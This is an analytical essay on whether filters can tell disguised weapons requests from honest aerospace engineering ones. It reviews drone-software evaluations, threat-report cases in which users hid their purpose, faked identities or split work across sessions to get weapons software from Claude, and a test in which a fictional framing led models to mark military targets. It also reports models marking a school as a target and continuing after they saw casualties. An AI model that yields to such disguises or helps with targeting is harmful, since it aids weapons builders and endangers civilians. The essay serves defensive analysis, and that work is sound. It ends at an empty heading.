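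Even if Vassilev's conclusion is right, it is weaker than the overlap argument for this topic, because it establishes only that at least one prompt gets through. It doesn't establish how many do, how hard they are to find or how many honest users a filter blocks. It would be true even of a filter that missed only one disguised request in a billion. The overlap argument gives rates for both missed disguised requests and blocked honest users, but someone has to measure the distance it depends on.

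The two arguments also have different consequences for updating a filter. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating regularly and preparing for attacks that succeed. The aim, according to NIST, is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible for odd prompts that no honest user would send, because a rule can block them with almost no effect on legitimate work. But if a disguised request matches what engineers ordinarily ask, a rule that blocks it also blocks those engineers.

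### Imperfect disguises

The overlap argument depends on the distance between disguised weapons requests and real civil ones being small. If the disguise is perfect, the distance is 0 and no filter can do better than chance. But the bound on a filter's performance depends on the requests that attackers actually send, and many attackers will write clumsily, ask for too much detail or show that they don't know the field they claim to work in.

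The result changes considerably if some disguises are good and others are bad. Suppose that 70% of disguised requests are so clumsy that no honest engineer would send them, and the other 30% match honest requests exactly. The distance is then 0.7. An ideal filter catches the clumsy 70% without blocking any legitimate requests. To catch 90%, it must also block two-thirds of the requests that look honest, including two-thirds of the legitimate ones. The view that no filter can separate the two uses may therefore be true only for the most skilled attackers, who are presumably also the most able to use the answer.

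Researchers could test how small the distance is. On an equal mix of legitimate and disguised requests, the highest possible accuracy is

accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

At a distance of 0.2, even an ideal filter is right only 60% of the time. If a classifier reached 85% on new examples, the distance would have to be about 0.7 or more, allowing for sampling error, and the pessimistic case would be much weaker. A poor score would be weaker evidence, as Garland notes, because the classifier might be a bad one. The test would also need real attackers' requests or good imitations of them, because a classifier could easily reach 85% on disguises that researchers wrote to a template, for the same reason that "2026" worked so well.

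### More than one message

The bound applies to whatever evidence the filter receives, so a longer conversation can raise the limit. If each message differs slightly between honest and hostile users, the differences accumulate. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) states the standard rule that, for independent observations, the combined distance is at most the sum of the separate distances. Ten messages at a distance of 0.05 each could therefore have a combined distance of at most 0.5.

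With enough independent messages, the combined distance approaches 1, as *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows for samples of text. The number needed for reliable detection grows roughly as 1/δ², where δ is the distance for one message. That is about 25 messages at a distance of 0.2 and 400 at 0.05, though the exact numbers depend on the reliability required.

Messages in a real conversation aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the filter. A consistent cover story makes each message less informative once the filter has seen the others, but later questions may reveal far more than the first ones did. If the attacker's messages match an honest engineer's throughout, the distance between the two stays at 0 and a longer record doesn't help the filter.

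The filter also needs this evidence before the model has given the useful answers. An attacker who needs answers to only a few civil aerospace questions may send too few messages for the differences to become detectable, and one with a longer project can split it across several accounts unless the developer can link them.

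## The view that the danger is overstated

Blocking honest engineers makes sense only if the same answers would have helped someone build a weapon, and sceptics doubt that they would. A successful disguise shows that the model answered, but whether the answer was correct and whether it changed what the user could build are separate questions.

### The sceptics' case

A short reply to the February 2026 post made much of the case that the danger is overstated. Its writer called recasting a forbidden request the oldest jailbreak trick there is, and denied that it was an unsolved problem. The writer also doubted that Opus 4.6 had produced a complete weapon system, arguing that in stories like this one, the phrase usually means a conceptual description that skips the hard parts, such as sensors, delays, an opponent's reactions and real-world integration. Such a description isn't a usable machine,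 however the request was worded.

The point about age is weak, because an old trick can still work. In the Sapienza University experiment, the family of techniques that includes context framing succeeded more than twice as often as plain requests. The point about deployment is much stronger. A design can be correct in every sentence and still leave out most of the work, since engineers usually discover how parts interfere with each other only after connecting and testing them.

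Terrorism researchers have made a broader version of this argument. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, use affordance theory, which considers what a tool lets a particular user do rather than what features it has. They find that AI makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but see little evidence that it greatly improves terrorists' ability to carry out attacks. Writers have imagined many new methods of attack, but few have shown a workable route from a prompt to such a method. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological research but has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability.

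They also point out that money and attention spent on this threat cannot go to others. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise predicts that the effect of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

Most of this evidence concerns propaganda, recruitment and research, not guidance software. The distinction between efficiency and new capability also matters less in engineering. A tool that cuts a small group's project from ten years to one only makes the work more efficient, but it may determine whether the group ever finishes.

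### Whether the answer is correct

A model that stops refusing may still answer badly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They then tried eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions. Accuracy dropped consistently, by as much as 92% in mathematics.

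Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on several of Anthropic's models, mostly with biology questions. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its usual accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, the model in the February post, lost 7.7% at its highest thinking effort. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to assume that a jailbreak will make a model's answers much worse.

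Their study does not rule out the sceptics' view. The questions were multiple choice, and each jailbreak was scored on the best of ten ways of asking. An attacker who didn't already know the answers couldn't tell which way was best. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, the average loss was 40%. Writing and correcting flight software is more like that task than like a multiple-choice exam.

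However, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and the loss of accuracy grew with the amount of text a jailbreak added. A short disguised request in plain language probably reduces the model's accuracy much less.

A more recent test by Vals AI, an American evaluation firm, shows that models can agree to a military task and still do it badly. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, models that agreed to pick out military targets in images regularly marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. An Anthropic spokesperson said today's most advanced systems aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The test measured image recognition, though, and a model that misreads images may still write good software.

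### What the drone simulations found

The best evidence on the engineering itself comes from evaluations that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published in September 2026. The team tested four Anthropic models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone with suitable computers can run.

Each model received a written brief and wrote software for a small drone in a simulation with wind and sensor errors. After each launch, the model received the result and flight records, revised its software and flew the drone again, up to a fixed number of launches. Conditions changed between launches so that a model couldn't memorize a scenario, but every model faced the same set of conditions.

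In one evaluation the software had to steer the drone into a vehicle that the researchers had marked at the start. There were nine settings, with five trials in each and 12 launches in each trial, which makes 540 launches per model. The settings varied how the vehicle moved, how visible it was and what surrounded it. These are the shares of launches that hit:

| Model | Parked and easy to see | Driving at road speed | All nine settings |
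| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

Results worsened quickly as the task became more realistic. Clutter beside the road reduced Opus 5's hit rate from 47% to 30%. When the vehicle had a dull colour, Opus 5 hit it in 8% of launches and the other models never did. No model consistently succeeded when the vehicle was camouflaged, evaded the drone or stood among decoys.

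In a second evaluation, the drone released a weight over a target. The researchers counted a flight as a success if the median miss was under five metres. With a stationary target, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 succeeded almost every time, and even Kimi K3 succeeded in 83% of flights. With a target moving at about three metres per second, Opus 5 succeeded in 76% and Kimi K3 in 53%. When the target weaved in gusting wind, Opus 5 fell to 28%, Mythos 5 to 7% and Mythos Preview to 4%, while Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 almost never succeeded.

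The remaining evaluation tested navigation when satellite positioning failed or gave false readings. All the models except Sonnet 5 could fly the route with a good signal. When the signal dropped out near the destination, Opus 5 finished within five metres in about a third of its flights, while Kimi K3 ended more than 100 metres away. Every model did badly when the signal drifted slowly, and none succeeded in the hardest setting.

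### Two readings of the same results

The results in the hard settings support the sceptics. The reply had listed an opponent's behaviour among the things that impressive-sounding designs leave out, and evasion was among the things that defeated every model in the strike test. The models also worked only in simulation, where a failed launch has no consequences and the next can follow immediately. A real builder has to replace broken hardware, find somewhere to fly and avoid attracting attention. The Red Team itself accepts that nothing substitutes for hardware tests when equipment has to work reliably on a battlefield.

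The gap between models counts against this view. Against a vehicle driving at road speed, Opus 5 hit on nearly half its launches and Sonnet 5 never hit, although both had the same brief and the same number of attempts. A sceptic who had tried only Sonnet 5 would have wrongly concluded that the software was beyond the reach of language models in general. Camouflage and evasion didn't always defeat the models either. In the release test, Mythos Preview came within five metres of a camouflaged, zigzagging car in 53% of flights, though that task didn't require a direct hit.

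The overall figure of 20% is easy to misread. It averages over settings that the researchers chose, several of them too hard for every model, and a different choice would have given a different average. It also includes launches that a model used to find its mistakes, so it measures the whole development effort more than the quality of the finished software. A model that missed six times while correcting its software and then hit six times in a row would score 50%, even though its finished software had worked on every launch.

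The figures are also less precise than 540 independent launches would make them. Launches within a trial depend on each other, because the model keeps revising the same software, and each setting had only five trials. The difference between 13% for Mythos Preview and 10% for Mythos 5 may be due to chance, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for the difference between Opus 5 and Kimi K3.

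Anthropic's researchers think the results are a lower bound, because the models had a fixed number of launches, no internet access, no library of finished solutions and no person studying the flight records closely. A motivated user would have more help. This argument is convincing for what a person and a model could achieve together in the simulator, but less convincing for real drones, because the simulated images were far simpler than what a real camera sees, and software that works in a simulation can fail on real equipment.

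The company that ran the tests also made four of the five models, and it uses the results to argue for more research on open-weight safety and for protecting democracies' advantage in AI chips. These are reasons for an outside group to repeat the tests. But a company gains little by exaggerating how well its own products can write weapons software, so it is unclear which way the results might be biased.

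The sceptics' argument may have been stronger in February than by September. The drone evaluations didn't include Opus 4.6, so they don't show what that model could have done. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that models a year earlier wouldn't have been as good at improving software for a drone or missile, according to Gulf News' *Yemen weapons cell used Claude to develop missile software*. Still, the evaluations compare five models at a single point in time, so they don't measure how fast any line of models has improved. Mythos 5 also scored below Mythos Preview in the strike test.

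### What the user could already do

Even a correct answer may make no difference. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means at hand. For a particular user and project, one could write it as

uplift = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ is the chance that the user succeeds with the model and p₀ is the chance without it. The drone evaluations say something about how good the model's contribution might be, but they include no human participants, so they measure neither chance. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not measure uplift directly. Doing so would require comparable groups of people attempting the same task with and without the model.

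The same software can give different groups very different uplift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skilled team would succeed 60% of the time alone and 65% of the time with a model. Its uplift is five percentage points, though the model may also save the team months of work. A group with hardware but no software engineers might go from 5% to 35%, an uplift of 30 points. Someone with neither hardware nor anywhere to test might still have almost no chance of success, however good the model's answer is.

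Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) suggests that some real users are not beginners. In the weapons-development cases it describes, people used Claude to write software for hardware they already had and understood. Sceptics can fairly say that these users didn't get their weapons programmes from a chatbot. But people who already have the hardware are also best able to use the software, which makes Claude's help more worrying.

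The most disputed of these cases is a cell in Houthi-controlled northern Yemen. *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that the cell replaced an engineering team with a commercial coding tool, and so got round the shortage of trained people that has usually kept such groups from advanced weapons. If that is right, the sceptics are wrong to treat hardware as the only serious obstacle. The evidence so far shows that the cell gave engineering work to a model, but not that the work led to a usable weapon. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded one, and the cell's only known test flight appears to have failed.

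Trevor Ball, a weapons analyst at Armament Research Services, says in Cebu Daily News' *AI users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to make advanced weapons using Claude* that the Houthis have nowhere near the production or technical capability to build hypersonic missiles, whatever they ask Claude. The same article quotes Adam Baron, a researcher on Yemen, who thinks outsiders underestimate the group's technical skill. If Baron is right, the Houthis are more dangerous than outsiders assume, but it is also less likely that a model supplied expertise they lacked.

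Hardware can also become less of an obstacle while the software improves. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, reported that the Houthis had imported custom missile parts from a Chinese supplier. Its analyst Fabian Hinz said in Mint's *The Houthis are building an advanced missile with Chinese parts* that the Houthis might already be manufacturing missiles or might be trying and failing. Nawaf Obaid of King's College London was more confident, saying in The National's *Houthis make ‘major leap’ building advanced missiles with greater Middle East range* (2026) that their main constraint was time rather than technical impossibility, although they couldn't yet build missiles in large numbers.

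The sceptics' argument is close to its strongest for ballistic missiles, because so much of the difficulty lies in building them, but it is weaker for small drones. Consumer drones are cheap and easy to buy, and Anthropic's researchers note that fighters have already converted them to carry grenades. An attacker would still have to test even good software, but wouldn't have to manufacture the drone.

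### When another model can do the work

Sceptics have a further argument even if a model gives real uplift. Blocking a request at one company achieves little if the user can get the same help from another model. Let p₂ be the user's chance of success with the best substitute still available. If the block works completely, it reduces the chance of success by

p₁ − p₂

Blocking a model can lower a user's chance of success by much less than the model's uplift, because the user can turn to a substitute. If a user would succeed 5% of the time with no model, 30% with a substitute and 35% with the blocked model, the uplift is 30 percentage points, but the block lowers the user's chance of success by only five.

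Open-weight models make this problem hard to solve because users can run them privately, where the developer can't screen conversations with a classifier or close an account. Training can also weaken a model's refusals, and Glazzard and colleagues point out that users can fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) to get around its protections. A large model still needs expensive computers and people who can run them, so a private copy isn't equally available to everyone.

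The drone evaluations give a rough idea of how much the substitute matters, though a launch score doesn't measure the chance of building a weapon. Kimi K3 was not far behind Opus 5 at dropping a weight on a stationary target, so blocking Opus 5 would deny a user little on that task. At hitting a vehicle driving at road speed, Kimi K3 scored 1.6% against 47% for Opus 5, so a block would have denied the user far more. Blocking one provider therefore has the most effect on tasks that are too hard for the free alternatives but not for the blocked model.

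That range shrinks as open-weight models improve. Anthropic typically placed the ones it tested between Sonnet and its Mythos-class models, and warned against relying on the gap for safety because it expects the gap to close. The sceptics conclude that restrictions on a commercial model can at best delay weapons work. The delay could still be valuable if it outlasts a particular war or gives defenders time to adapt.

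The available substitutes also include other commercial models, some of which don't require a disguise. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that in the Vals tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one military target in 79% of its responses to plain requests, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 78%. The rates for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were only slightly lower, at 73% and 71%, so a user who wanted this kind of help would have had little reason to change provider. A model that marks targets in images may still refuse to write guidance software, so these figures don't show how easily someone could replace a blocked engineering answer.

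Real users have already combined tools. According to Anthropic, a China-based actor who built military targeting software ran a privately hosted model alongside Claude. The Yemen cell had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline, without Claude, before Anthropic closed its accounts.

But these users chose Claude when they could have looked elsewhere, and the Yemen cell kept using it even though safeguards blocked many of its requests. That suggests Claude was at least better or more convenient than the alternatives. If a better filter had pushed them to a private model, they would probably have had weaker help, but Anthropic would have had no conversations from which to discover the project.

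## What happened when the purpose was hidden or recast

Two sources from late 2026 give better evidence than the February post, which reported a single unchecked success. Anthropic's September threat report describes real users who concealed what they were building, without a comparison group of users who were open about it. A November study by Vals AI compared the same requests with and without a false purpose, but it tested whether models would mark targets in images and involved no aerospace code.

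### The Yemen cell

The cell in northern Yemen, which Anthropic labels GTG-87001, was developing a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. To write the GNC software, its members ran several copies of Claude at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the first one's code.

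The cell hid its goals and the products the software was for. It also divided the work among many sessions so that no single session revealed the full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The members returned within hours of the guided rocket's apparently failed test to ask Claude to help work out what had gone wrong.

Leaving out the product is simpler than the trick in the February post because the user doesn't need a civil story. There may also be no false statement for a filter to catch. GNC work for an unnamed vehicle is mostly tasks that booster recovery and weapons share. Even the question about the failed test could have come from a university rocketry club, at least if it contained no detail that revealed the weapon.

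At least three things could explain why some of the cell's requests got through. Concealment may have made a weapons request look innocent. Some requests may have been so ordinary that Claude would have answered them from anyone, with or without concealment. Or the safeguards may not have covered the subject properly, in which case an open request might have succeeded too.

The report doesn't give enough information to choose between these. It has no count of the cell's requests or of the blocked ones, so "many" could mean most of them or a small fraction. Anthropic also doesn't quote the requests or say whether the blocked ones were mainly those that mentioned a weapon. If they were, that would be good evidence that concealment made the difference.

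The case is good evidence that people who hide their purpose can get help with weapons engineering from a commercial model. It is much weaker evidence about the disguise in the February post, because nothing in the report suggests that the cell used booster recovery as its cover.

### A false identity

In another case, GTG-17001, a user in China claimed to be an original equipment manufacturer in the American defence sector and worked with Claude on a system for intercepting torpedoes. Together they produced a specification for its fire control (the logic that aims and times the weapon), a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, and a comparison with American naval programmes. Claude also wrote parts of the fire-control software and a plan for testing it. Anthropic believes the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer and was preparing the proposal for the Chinese navy.

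This user disguised their identity but left the task openly military. The claimed identity didn't fit the work very well, because the specification and the proposal were in Chinese, and the specification was meant to win approval from a Chinese manufacturer.

It isn't clear that the false identity should have helped. Anthropic's Usage Policy prohibits weapons design and development, and the company closed the account for breaking both that policy and its restrictions on where people may use Claude. A real American manufacturer who asked for the same work would apparently have broken the weapons rule too. Claude still helped with a long weapons proposal, which suggests weak enforcement of that rule, regardless of the lie's effect. The lie may have mattered if Claude hesitated until it heard the claim, but the report doesn't mention any refusals in this case.

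The user also had Claude play a role, a common jailbreak technique. Here the role was a hostile expert who criticised each draft of the proposal, and Anthropic describes it as a way to speed up review, not to evade safeguards.

### Requests that looked mundane

The case closest to a recast purpose is GTG-27006, which involved purchasing. A user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau sought goods with both civil and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. One order was for German-made magnetic sensors, which the user said were for civilian biomedical work. Other orders included solar-cell material for spacecraft and oxygen systems for aircrews. The user also secured a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

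Anthropic says this activity is especially hard to identify because each request looks ordinary. Purchasing staff at thousands of honest companies also ask for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Even with the full record, Anthropic couldn't confirm that the final customer for some orders was connected to the Russian government or defence industry.

But the user also had Claude write briefings for a director that explicitly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. This partly undermines the explanation that the requests were too ordinary to catch, since some of them stated the purpose outright. The report doesn't say whether any safeguard reacted to them.

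Much of the deception was also aimed at other people. Besides being exposed to a disguise, Claude helped write one by drafting emails that obscured the real buyer's identity from suppliers. Gemini reportedly also helped write a disguise in February, but it was aimed at another model.

### Why the cases say little about cause

In the other weapons-development cases, too, disguise seems to have been only part of the problem. A team of Russian freelancers used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. The design allowed the drones to select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine and sorted its targets into "enemy" and "friendly", work that would be hard to pass off as civil robotics. Anthropic says that users in all four weapons-development cases split their work across sessions to conceal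 what they were doing, but the only specific evasion it describes in this case is the use of private servers to get around geographic restrictions.

Eight of the nine accounts linked to the team were used only for ordinary freelance work. The team's members really were civil programmers, which a weapons developer might pretend to be, and they also did military work.

In the Chinese targeting software case, the user changed the default scenario halfway through to 12 targets in Taiwan. That revealed the likely opponent, but the software had dealt with jamming radars and suppressing air defences from the start. Claude had already helped to build it before that change, so a missing restriction explains Claude's help at least as well as a successful disguise does.

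The report gives a refusal rate for only one case, which concerns malware. An Iranian user with accounts in 16 single-person organisations built tools for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious direct requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into fragments across smaller, later sessions, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those.

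This supports the idea that hiding a purpose helps, though the comparison is rough. The user chose which requests to make openly and which to split up, so the two groups of requests probably differed in content. Developers also already had guardrails against cyber misuse, so the same user might have met fewer refusals with an open request about conventional weapons.

In the biology part of the report, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit papers from it that described the changes to the virus in less alarming terms. The new description may be why Claude helped, but editing a paper is also a different task from planning the work, and the users had changed how they reached the model.

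The other episode involved the company whose platform had carried those requests. Its developer wanted software that would take the biology questions Claude refused and send them to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code. The developer presented it as a remedy for over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The developer may have believed this, since some of the platform's academic customers were unhappy about being blocked. To Anthropic, the code was a tool for evading its safeguards.

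A stated purpose can also be sincere but wrong. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of employees thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Even a filter that could detect lying would not have flagged what those employees said about their work. An engineer working on one component of a weapon could be in the same position if an employer described the project as civil.

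Anthropic can report only the users it caught, which is another reason for caution. Someone whose requests matched an honest engineer's throughout would have left little for an investigator to notice. In Anthropic's own view, open malice is often a sign that a user isn't very sophisticated. The published cases therefore probably include too large a share of poor disguises. Nobody outside the company can check how strong this bias is, and Anthropic may not know either.

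### A test with and without a false purpose

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) provides the comparison that the misuse cases lack. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals built a three-dimensional scene of an imaginary battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers and armoured vehicles as well as civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They took images from almost 200 camera positions to imitate footage from attack, bomber and observation drones, and asked models to mark the military targets. The whole study covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

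The researchers sent the request plainly and also with a fictional framing, meaning a claim that made the task seem harmless. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* gives the results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* adds those for GPT-6.1 Sol. The middle columns of this table show the share of responses that marked at least one target:

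| Model | Plain request | Fictional framing | Share of the possible increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 90% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% | 72% |

The last column adjusts for where each model started. If p is the share of responses that marked a target on a plain request and f is the share with the framing, the column gives

(f − p) / (1 − p)

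Sonnet 5.5 already marked targets in 36% of responses, so that rate could rise by at most 64 percentage points. It rose by 46 points, or 72% of the possible increase.

Changes this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Even with only 50 responses per condition, a rise from 36% to 82% would be more than five times its standard error. The fictional framing clearly caused most of the compliance in these three models.

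It is less clear what the framing overcame. According to CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026), OpenAI's models usually refused the plain request or returned an empty list. An empty list could be a quiet refusal, or it could mean that the model identified no military target. The second explanation is unlikely for most of the images, because the same models marked something in nearly all of them under the framing.

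The battlefield was fictional, so a model that accepted the framing was right about where the pictures came from. Its mistake, if it made one, was to conclude that nobody could use the answer for a real attack. IBTimes UK reports that Vals also tried real drone footage from the war in Ukraine. Opus 5.5 gave targeting information without refusing, while GPT-6.1 Sol refused at first and complied when given the framing. The effect therefore wasn't limited to artificial images, although these were individual trials, not a second full experiment.

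In another test, the researchers altered the images but kept the details that mattered for targeting. Opus 5.5's refusal rate in one sequence fell from about 90% to about 20%. A filter that read only the text of the request couldn't have detected the changes to the images. Opus 5.5 did sometimes recognize the framing as a disguise, and one refusal quoted by CNews gave the reason that the images were too realistic to rule out real use.

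### Models that needed no disguise

Opus 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, did not strongly refuse plain requests. Opus 5.5 marked a target in about 71% of its responses to them, and Inkling 2 Small did so in 78%. The framing could therefore have raised Opus 5.5's rate by at most 29 percentage points.

Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that about half of the models identified targets immediately, and almost all complied once they received the framing. Wilkins (2026), in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*, quotes the researchers as finding that "every model gave targets at least some of the time".

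The satellite test separates the two kinds of failure more clearly. Vals showed the models real images of Minab in southern Iran, where an elementary school stands beside a military complex. An American strike had hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. The images dated from 2024 and 2025, before the strike. Each model had 32 trials with the fictional framing and 32 without. These are the trials in which it marked the school as a target:

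| Model | Plain request | Fictional framing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 of 32 | 23 of 32 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 of 32 | 13 of 32 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 32 | 9 of 32 |

(EconoTimes gives the OpenAI results as percentages, and the counts here are the only ones that match them.)

The framing made no detectable difference to Opus 5.5 but seems to have been decisive for the OpenAI models. If it had no effect on Astra and the trials were independent, the probability that all nine cases would fall in the framed condition would be about one in a thousand. Zero in 32 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, so a model might still sometimes mark the school on a plain request.

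Whether a model marks the school depends on both its willingness to select targets and its ability to recognise them. A willing model with perfect recognition would have marked the military complex and not the school, so Opus 5.5 seriously misread the image as well as failing to refuse.

The study's other setting tested whether models would stop when the harm became visible. Each model reported whether it could see people in drone images. If it reported people, a simulated strike followed and the model saw the aftermath. Most models continued. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted in its reasoning that one image seemed to show casualties and concluded "that's fine, just report". CNews reports that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra began to refuse after several steps, but continued to the end under the fictional framing.

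A longer conversation may not be enough to expose and block a disguised request, because extra evidence helps only if the safeguard treats it as a reason to stop. DeepSeek's model had enough information to recognise the harm, which was not disguised.

### Why willingness varied so much

Differences between generations of models also suggest that developers' training choices matter a great deal. In the satellite test, Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target of any kind in 6% of responses. Opus 5.5 did so in 92%, and the increase did not require a better disguise. Grok's rate fell from 44% to 13% over the same period, NDTV reports.

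Vals connects the change at Anthropic to a new version of Claude's constitution, published in January 2026. This document sets out how Claude should behave, and is separate from the constitutions that Anthropic uses to train its classifiers. Vals says the new version drops the earlier one's emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but much else changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5, presumably including their ability to interpret satellite images. Only Anthropic is in a position to test the explanation properly, by training two otherwise similar models on the different versions.

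The February post concerned Opus 4.6, which came between these two models. If models were already becoming more willing to comply by then, Opus 4.6 may have been less resistant to the booster story than the post's author assumed. This is speculation, because marking targets in an image is a different task from designing a drone, and a model can refuse one much more readily than the other.

No classifier blocked any of Vals AI's requests, even though Anthropic had launched classifiers for weapons development two months earlier. Every refusal came from the model itself. Anthropic's classifiers may have been meant for engineering work rather than images. The result doesn't show whether a classifier for target marking would work. It shows only that trained refusal was the main safeguard and that a false purpose defeated it in several models.

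### How far the result carries over to aerospace

The fictional framing and the booster story belong to the same family of techniques, in Giarrusso and colleagues' terms. Vals provides strong evidence that changing the stated purpose of a task, without changing the task itself, can reverse a model's decision.

The fictional framing hides less than the booster story does. It hides only the connection to real violence, because the model still has to find military targets. The booster story hides the military subject as well. A classifier that recognised requests to mark people and vehicles for attack could block the request despite the fictional framing, with little effect on most honest users. The same approach would be much less effective against a request for GNC software that never mentions a target.

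The tasks also differ in how much the user gets from one successful answer. A marked image is all the user asked for, while one piece of flight software is only part of a vehicle. But Vals didn't measure whether the marks would be accurate enough for a real weapon or comply with the law of armed conflict, or how the models would perform in a military system. It also didn't ask models to order strikes, which they typically refuse to do. Delays and limited onboard computing power currently make general-purpose models impractical for live targeting. The researchers are more worried that people could use these models to label large amounts of battlefield footage, then train smaller targeting systems on it.

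### How the developers replied

Vals informed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 1 November 2026 and waited two weeks before publishing. CNews reports that one company, which the researchers don't name, called the problem one of the most serious gaps in its safeguards.

Anthropic accepted the findings and called the outcomes "not acceptable". Its spokesperson Eduardo Maia Silva told TechCrunch that the examples broke the company's rules, and that Anthropic was building more safeguards, widening its testing and strengthening enforcement, which includes banning users. Anthropic had announced rules against using Claude to build software for targeting, fire control or engagement on 8 October, a few weeks before Vals reported its results to the company, but its newest models still marked targets on request.

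OpenAI's spokesperson Nate Evans said the company prohibits using its public models to facilitate violence or to support unauthorised national security activities. OpenAI is updating how its models handle requests about drones and drone software, and CNews reports that the updates will also cover disguised requests. Covering disguised requests would improve OpenAI's models more than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's models mostly withheld help until they were given a false purpose. Anthropic would first need to train Opus 5.5 to refuse the undisguised request.

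## The view that imperfect filters are worth their cost

Anthropic launched classifiers to detect weapons development after finding that people had used Claude to build weapons. In September 2026 it conceded that the classifiers "will be imperfect" because the engineering is dual-use, but thought it better to "implement something and iterate on it" than to do nothing about the risk.

Someone who holds this view can accept most of the statistical argument against filters. Many attackers are careless, and a filter that stops them and slows down the others may prevent enough harm to justify blocking some honest requests. The two sides then disagree mainly about how many honest requests a developer has to block for each hostile one, and how much harm each mistaken block does.

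### The new classifiers and the new rules

According to Anthropic, the new classifiers detect and block traffic related to high-yield explosives and weapons development. In its September post on drones, the company doesn't give their catch rate or false-positive rate, or say whether they cover flight software that could steer either a weapon or a civil vehicle. A classifier that reacts only to explicit weapons requests would block few honest engineers but miss most disguised requests. Blocking guidance, navigation and control software in general would catch most of those requests, but it would also block many honest engineers.

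Anthropic published a revised policy on 8 October 2026 that took effect on 12 November. La Opinión's *Anthropic actualiza las reglas de Claude y prohíbe el maltrato extremo* (2026) explains that Anthropic already prohibited weapons development. The revision adds detail in response to attempts to use its models for weapons control software. The general ban was therefore in force when Vals AI sent Anthropic its results on 1 November, but the more explicit wording was not.

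Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from developing or operating software or components for testing or operating weapons, including for targeting, fire control or engagement. It also bars them from putting weapons on drones or other unmanned vehicles and from developing systems for delivering weapons. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that the ban covers guidance and control software. The rule doesn't use the word "guidance", but software that steers a missile is clearly software for operating a weapon.

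These rules depend on what the software is for. The same navigation code is allowed on a survey drone and banned on an armed one, so a classifier has to infer the code's purpose before it can apply the rules.

The wording also leaves some hard cases. The ban extends to "other systems" designed to deliver destructive force, which could include NASA's DART if read literally. Anthropic presumably would not enforce it that way, but Fortem's net-firing DroneHunter is less clear. A human reviewer can ask about the project before deciding, whereas a classifier has to decide from the conversation.

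Anthropic prohibits users from deliberately bypassing its safeguards, for example by jailbreaking, without its permission. This rule won't deter someone building a missile, but because it covers the disguise itself, Anthropic can close an account without first proving what the answers were for.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

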